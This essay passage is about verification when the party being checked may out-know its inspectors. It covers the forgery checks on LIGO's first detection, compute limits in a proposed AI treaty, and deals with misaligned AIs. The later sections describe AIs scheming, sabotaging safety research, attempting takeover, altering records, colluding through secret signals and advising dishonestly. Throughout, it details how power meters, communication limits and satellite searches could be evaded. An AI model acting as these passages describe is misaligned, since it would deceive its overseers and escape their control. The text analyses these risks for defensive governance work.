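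and compared it with the recording. In *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, he reports that all 30 signals he could calculate were consistent with a signal that had entered at the light sensors. When the team deliberately added a false signal to the control system in October, the mismatch was obvious.

Evans's test was a successful version of ARC's idea, since it checked whether a normal-looking reading had arisen in the normal way. It worked because LIGO's engineers had designed the system and knew what each filter did. But it did not detect the false signal the team created by pushing a mirror with a calibration laser, because the mirror had really moved. Only a separate monitor on the laser revealed that signal.

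The team therefore had to rule out other ways of pushing a mirror. LIGO calculated in an internal report (2015) that a magnetic field strong enough to produce the signal would have caused a huge reading on the magnetometers, which had recorded nothing unusual. Pushing a mirror with light would have taken about a watt of carefully varied laser power, far more than a laser pointer provides. LIGO's *How do we know GW150914 was real?* adds that the team checked more than 200,000 other measurements of the detectors and their surroundings and found no sign of a disturbance that could explain the signal.

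The inquiry did find a gap in the monitoring of an electrical device that pushes on a mirror in each detector. The device has test sockets on the front that are always active, and its monitors were not sensitive enough to detect a false signal fed in through the sockets. The best evidence against such an attack was that inspectors found nothing plugged in, but they did not check the Louisiana detector until 8 days after the event, or the Washington State detector until 15 days after. Card readers on the doors showed no unauthorized entry, although the records were better in Washington State. By mid-October the team had verified the code running on the control computers, but nobody had read through it to look for malicious instructions.

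Evans thought the easiest attack would be to hide a music player inside this device at each site. The forger would have had to calculate a realistic signal, correct it for the different electronics at the two sites, and play it with millisecond timing. Somebody would also have needed several hours alone with the equipment, and then several more to remove the players from sealed boxes without leaving a trace. Evans knew nobody who could do all of this. He concluded that a fake was possible but would have taken a conspiracy among LIGO's most knowledgeable people.

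Reitze and his colleagues could think of only four people who knew enough about both the equipment and the software to fake the signal and hide the evidence. They questioned all four and found no plausible motive. Rainer Weiss, who had first proposed the observatory, recalled in TED's *How to catch a ripple in spacetime* (2016) that the team took almost two weeks to become convinced that hackers were not responsible. The team accepted a pair of black holes as the simplest explanation.

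LIGO's scientists were right to conclude that their signal was not faked, but a verifier could not use all of their reasoning. They calculated that random noise would produce such a coincidence less than once in 203,000 years. Like the pⁿ in the formula for several sensors, that figure covers only accidents, not q, the chance that the whole scene was faked. Their estimate of q rested largely on knowing who could have faked the signal, and on those people having no reason to. LIGO also owned the buildings, the detectors and the door locks. A prover under a treaty has an obvious motive to cheat, and if it understands physics better than the verifier, the verifier cannot list everything it is able to do.

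Better evidence that LIGO could detect real events came from instruments it did not control. In August 2017 LIGO and the European detector Virgo recorded two neutron stars merging, and about two seconds later NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays. Dozens of telescopes then found the fading glow in the same part of the sky. Faking that event would have required deceiving observatories around the world and in orbit, most of which had no connection with LIGO.

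## Agreements that depend on physical monitoring

The verifier of an agreement needs less certainty than LIGO's physicists, who wanted to know whether a signal was real. Monitoring works if the prover decides that cheating is not worth the risk, which requires only a good enough chance of catching a breach. That chance can be quite low, but it must be much higher if a breach would make the prover impossible to punish.

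### How good monitoring has to be

Let G be what the prover gains from an undetected breach, F the penalty it suffers if the verifier catches it, and p the probability that the verifier does. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − p)G − pF

and complying is worth nothing. Compliance pays at least as well if the first amount is zero or less, which means

p ≥ G / (G + F)

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the threshold is a detection probability of 0.1, so monitoring that misses nine breaches in ten would still be enough to deter a breach. Supporters of a nuclear test ban argued similarly that hidden tests would not be worth conducting.

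The prover chooses how to cheat, so p is the detection probability for the least risky method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies this rule to data centres. If inspectors would catch 60 percent of breaches at declared sites but only 5 percent at secret ones, a sensible cheat would build a secret site, so p is 5 percent. The rule can fail if the prover spreads many small breaches across several methods.

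A more serious difficulty is that the verifier can only estimate p, and a prover that understands physics better may know the estimate is wrong. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a one in ten chance that the prover has an undetectable way to cheat, and that otherwise the verifier would catch a breach 30 percent of the time. Its average chance of catching a breach is then 27 percent, above the 10 percent it needs. But a prover that has the secret method cheats because it runs no risk, and only a prover without the method faces the 30 percent risk and complies. The agreement therefore fails one time in ten, and the verifier's records show no breach in either case.

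Penalties can fail too. If the gain from a breach is 10 and the penalty only 1, the verifier has to catch 91 percent of breaches to deter them. If the penalty is zero, it has to catch them all. A state that secretly built a decisive weapon, or an AI that took control of the institutions meant to restrain it, might face no penalty even if everybody knew what it had done. Detection then helps only if it comes early enough for someone to stop the breach. *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, covers detection but not what response would deter a violator.

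### Agreements between states

Rival states may not differ much in their understanding of physics, because each can use its own AI systems and scientists to examine the evidence. Nuclear arms control has long benefited from each side's ability to examine the evidence itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that there is no equivalent yet for AI.

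The leading states are also close in AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A six-month lead in ordinary engineering would rarely help anyone falsify a power meter's readings, but a lead in AI could matter much more if AI systems took over AI research. The same researchers think this might produce far more capable systems within months or a couple of years.

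Their estimate appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025. It proposes a worldwide halt under a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The main limits are on training, the process that creates an AI model:

- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
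- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility within 120 days.

MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. People could keep small clusters without oversight, but these would be too slow for a large training run.

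Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. This looks feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips.

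At declared facilities, the draft would allow inspectors, cameras, sensors, monitoring features inside the chips and reruns of declared work. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance about what chips are doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must continually confirm that they stay off. Similarly, a factory must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track them. These rules suit a verifier that distrusts its own instruments, because doubt stops the activity. But a prover that could spoof the instruments perfectly would give the verifier no reason to doubt them, so the rules would not take effect.

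The draft also bans research into more efficient AI chips and better training methods. The ban on chip research would help to prevent a prover from secretly getting more operations out of each joule. Better training methods would let a prover train the same model with fewer operations. The 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in three days.

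Physical sensors can do little to enforce a ban on research. MIRI suggests using interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers instead. It estimates that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. Scher calls this part of the plan one of its weak points. It would be weaker still if a laboratory used AI systems for its research, because few people could be interviewed or inform on the laboratory.

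The draft's challenge inspections also have a weakness. They are meant to let a country ask for a search of a suspected site within 24 hours, but the council must approve each one by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. Other countries could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, and the draft allows them to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. But two nuclear powers might not believe each other's threats to carry out such a severe penalty.

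MIRI thinks the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but would become less effective as AI advances. It was optimistic partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have improved a great deal since then, and unreleased ones have helped find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. An agreement drafted today would probably also have to monitor what existing models do, which MIRI expects to be harder.

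### Watching declared data centres

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much a power meter could contribute to such an agreement if nobody could forge its readings. They assumed the prover did the work it declared, and asked how much extra computation it could hide.

The prover's advantage is that the energy an operation uses is not fixed. It depends on the numbers involved, the format in which the chip stores them and the voltage, all of which the prover controls and the meter cannot see. Let h be the fraction of the chips' capacity that the declared work uses. Let r_high and r_low be the most and least energy that a declared operation might plausibly take, and r_hidden the least energy for a hidden one. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the energy available limits the hidden work, as a fraction of capacity, to

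h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

The prover does its declared work with as little energy as possible, lets the verifier assume that the work took more, and uses the difference for hidden work. As an invented example, suppose the declared work uses half of the chips' capacity, each declared operation takes between 0.6 and 1.0 units of energy, and each hidden operation takes 0.4. The prover can save 0.4 units on each declared operation, which is enough for one hidden operation, so it can hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.4, or half of the chips' capacity.

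The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over, and using a smaller number format can help. Nvidia's A100 chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes half the available time, the chip can do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have done 16-bit operations in the whole period.

Measurements on A100s gave the following results, converted here to a hall of 5,000 chips:

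| Case | Hidden work, as a fraction of capacity | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | Up to 1.16 | Up to 5,800 |
| Power readings alone, with a schedule designed to evade the meter | At least 0.41 | At least 2,050 |
| Strictest extra conditions | Up to 0.059 | Up to 295 |

The extra conditions include letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, which narrows the range of energy the work could plausibly have used. Even then, the figure of 295 A100s is equivalent to about 100 H100s, six times as many as MIRI's draft would let anyone run without monitoring. The worst-case figures are cautious, since a real schedule might not combine everything that favours the prover. But Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the verifier has a perfect meter, which no real verifier has.

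The same formula supports MIRI's rule about switching chips off. If the declared work is zero, then h is zero, and the prover can't use declared work to conceal other computation. Any remaining slack comes from overheads such as fans and idle chips, and a hall that is completely off shouldn't need those either. The verifier then has to look for a hidden cable or battery, which is much simpler than estimating the energy of each operation.

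Other proposals would monitor data traffic instead of power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier could later ask the prover to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, describes combining simple monitoring hardware with a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

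Both sides would need to trust the monitoring equipment, but neither wants to trust the other's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding this problem by letting each side use its own processors and compare results. According to another version of the document, titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the only parts both sides must trust are analogue components that they can inspect.

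Using simple components is a sensible way to reduce the number of places where a prover could hide a trick. An inspector is more likely to understand a simple component than a processor with billions of transistors. The design still needs guards and inspections to ensure that the equipment is genuine and correctly connected. A prover who knows more physics than the inspector might also know of an effect in a simple component that the inspector would not recognize, although there would be fewer effects to choose from.

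### Chips that nobody has declared

None of these methods helps with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as the permitted amount of computing power falls. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because they need large, distinctive cooling equipment. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. But a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with no unusual cooling on the outside.

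The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is therefore 625 times MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. At the utilization MIRI assumes, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours.

Sales records narrow the search. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for, and investigators could not rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner actively concealed it.

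A prover could put such a site somewhere unexpected. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train a model with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The heat would probably be detectable only in very shallow or calm water, though microphones might help. But installing the equipment at sea would be hard to hide, and mines and ordinary industrial buildings would be easier options, according to the study. A prover could use either without knowing any physics that the verifier doesn't.

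Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the natural defence against a state that understands physics better than its inspectors, because that knowledge would do little to protect it from a disloyal engineer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists both among its six layers of verification. It considers whistleblower programmes and interviews closer to ready than the technical layers, which a determined state could probably evade until much more research is done. How well whistleblowing and intelligence gathering work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

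### Political will in the United States and China

No agreement of this kind exists. In the conference version of its draft, MIRI acknowledges that governments lack the political will for one, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and answered that he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. Good monitoring could ease Vance's worry about China, but the two governments would first have to want a limit on AI development.

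Any agreement on limits would need someone to keep its inspection methods up to date. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes a new AI inspectorate modelled on the bodies that monitor chemical weapons and nuclear tests. It notes that chemical weapons inspection procedures written in 1997 still largely work, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years of service, which forces experienced people to leave. Under the same rule, an AI inspectorate would lose expertise while the people it inspected became more expert.

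### Agreements with an AI

Two states may be able to keep the gap in their understanding of physics small, but an agreement between people and a superintelligent AI would start with a very large gap. Most writers on the subject therefore focus on an earlier stage, when an AI might have unintended goals but could not yet take over.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical deal in 2028 between an AI system and its developers. The developers give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In exchange, the AI reveals its real goals, stops sabotaging safety research and reports any security flaws it knows about. According to the post, a much more powerful AI might ignore the offer and try to take over.

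A variation on the deterrence condition shows why power matters so much. Suppose an attempted takeover succeeds with probability s. Success is worth G to the AI, and nobody can then punish it. Failure costs it F. The AI does better by accepting a payment D if

D ≥ sG − (1 − s)F

Let G be 1,000 and F be 10. If an AI's takeover attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a payment of 0.1 is enough. The required payment rises to 91 at a 10 percent chance and 495 at 50 percent. The chance of detection hardly affects these figures, since everyone would eventually notice a successful takeover. Redwood Research sets its boundary at about the same point, focusing on AIs with no more than around a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future.

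*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* divides what people might want to buy into three kinds of goods according to how easily they can check them:

| What the AI provides | When people can verify it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that it has unintended goals | Often at once |
| Useful work, such as safety research | Sometimes at once, sometimes only later |
| Not attempting a takeover | Probably only later, unless people also reduce its ability to attempt one |

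An AI that understands physics better than the verifier can prove that it knows something, but it cannot easily prove that it is withholding nothing. For example, if the AI reveals a way to make a power meter read zero, the verifier can try it on a meter in its own laboratory and know within the hour whether it works. The verifier has no comparable test for the AI's claim that the meter has no other flaws.

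The taxonomy's author thinks people underrate this problem and recommends deals that both sides can complete and check in the near future. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* adds that monitoring an AI's behaviour and written reasoning, the usual way to detect secret plans, is often inadequate.

Redwood Research suggests postponing some of the checking. Most of the payment would stay in escrow until society is stable and people have better tools for examining the AI's past conduct and motives. This gives the AI a financial interest in a future where people remain in control. The approach is reasonable for an AI that expects a takeover to fail, but it offers little protection against one that expects to succeed, because that AI could take what is in escrow. The later investigation would also need accurate records of what the AI did, and an AI that could alter its records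 would have years to do so.

The AI also has a verification problem. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable when they try to work out what is true, because people control so much of what happens to them. Developers can invent documents for an AI to learn from, and the AI normally forgets a negotiation once it ends. Even if the AI understands physics better than its developers, it can't use that knowledge to check a promise when all its evidence comes through equipment they own. The developers' control of the measurement chain can therefore matter more than the AI's understanding of it, but that control protects people only while they keep it, and it makes their own promises harder for the AI to believe.

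None of these proposals gives people a way to verify a superintelligent AI's promise to behave well. The taxonomy's remaining option is to reduce what the AI can do, so that less depends on the promise.

### Asking only for coarse limits

An agreement is easier to monitor if its terms require only rough limits on distance, time or energy, because small unknown effects then matter less. Location checks can show more reliably that a chip is in the right country than that it is in the right building. It is also easier to confirm that a data hall uses no power than that it uses its power for permitted work.

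Limiting communication between chips is a more ambitious version of this idea. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions send very little data. Scher suggests dividing chips into small groups and allowing only slow connections between the groups.

For example, an update for a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes, so 10,000 updates would take around six months. Sending a user a thousand-word answer over the same connection takes about a twentieth of a millisecond.

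The cable's speed limits how much data can cross it, but not how much data training needs. If the prover found a way to compress the updates a hundredfold, the six months would shrink to less than two days. MIRI's draft therefore bans research into such training methods, so the physical limit again depends on a ban that is hard to verify. A hidden second connection would also defeat the limit, just as a hidden power cable defeats a meter.

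### Acting before the gap opens

Verifiers can do some of their work early, while they still understand the prover's equipment. They can count and register chips, examine how the chips are built, record how a building normally operates and seal the equipment. MIRI argues for an early agreement partly for this reason, and warns that verification will become harder the longer AI advances and may eventually become impossible.

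Records made early should stay reliable longer than seals. Once the verifier has stored copies of a chip register in its own country, later advances in the prover's physics cannot change what inspectors saw. A seal has to resist whatever tools the prover has years later, and people with simple tools can already defeat most seals within minutes. Cryptography inside chips also becomes less secure over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that if someone breaks an algorithm built into the hardware, the only remedy is to replace the hardware.

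Early records also have to be complete. A register made today would leave out any of the roughly one million untraced chips that their owners hid, and a baseline measurement of a building would include any deception already under way. The verifier must also be right that the gap in physics knowledge does not exist yet, which is hard to know if the other state has a secret laboratory.

### Removing materials instead of watching conduct

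A verifier that cannot tell how the prover uses its chips could insist that the prover have none. MIRI considered an agreement to destroy AI chips and dismantle the factories that make them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond and keep the penalty for cheating credible. If the chips still existed, a violator could start using them at once.

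MIRI preferred to keep the chips because they are useful and because it thinks inspectors can monitor them. The second reason is much weaker if the party being checked understands physics better than the inspectors. MIRI's draft leans towards removal when a country withdraws, since that country must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. MIRI also mentions putting important equipment in third countries, which could seize it, and giving the United States and China switches that permanently disable each other's chips.

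Removing chips simplifies verification but does not eliminate the need for it. Inspectors can watch a machine crush a chip, but they also need to know that the chip is real and that no others are hidden. Warhead inspectors likewise have to rule out dummies. Ordinary computers would remain, and better engineering could reduce the amount of material a violator needs, since today's processors use hundreds of thousands of times more energy than thermodynamics requires.

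Agreements that depend on physical monitoring are still probably the best available response. Even a prover with better theories must build things, and a chip factory requires rare machines, pure materials and a large workforce. Better physics might reduce those needs considerably, but the prover would have to achieve that without the laboratories and factories where people normally test new ideas.

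### Advice from other AIs

An outmatched verifier could use its own AI to examine the sensors, search for flaws and interpret the readings. Redwood Research's plan for delayed checking relies on this, because Redwood expects people to have far more capable AI systems that they can trust by the time they judge the earlier AI.

The adviser has to be skilled enough to understand the prover's methods, so it may also be skilled enough to deceive the verifier. A skilled adviser lowers the chance that the apparatus has an unnoticed flaw, but the bound on false readings must then also include the chance that the adviser is wrong or dishonest. If the first chance falls from 20 percent to 2 percent and the second is 10 percent, the bound falls only from 20 percent to 12 percent.

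Two AIs might also cooperate against the people who use them. Redwood Research includes secret signals between AIs among the things it would pay an AI to reveal. AI advisers built by rival states seem less likely to collude, which is another reason to expect agreements between states to be easier than an agreement with an AI.

The verifier can limit the damage by using the adviser only for tasks whose results it can check. If the adviser describes a flaw, the verifier can reproduce the attack without trusting the adviser. Repairs need more caution, since an adviser could propose one that removes a known flaw and introduces another. A dishonest adviser might also keep quiet about a flaw, so the verifier should not treat silence as evidence that an instrument is sound. If the verifier relaxes its other checks because the adviser found nothing, it could be worse off with a dishonest adviser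 than with none.
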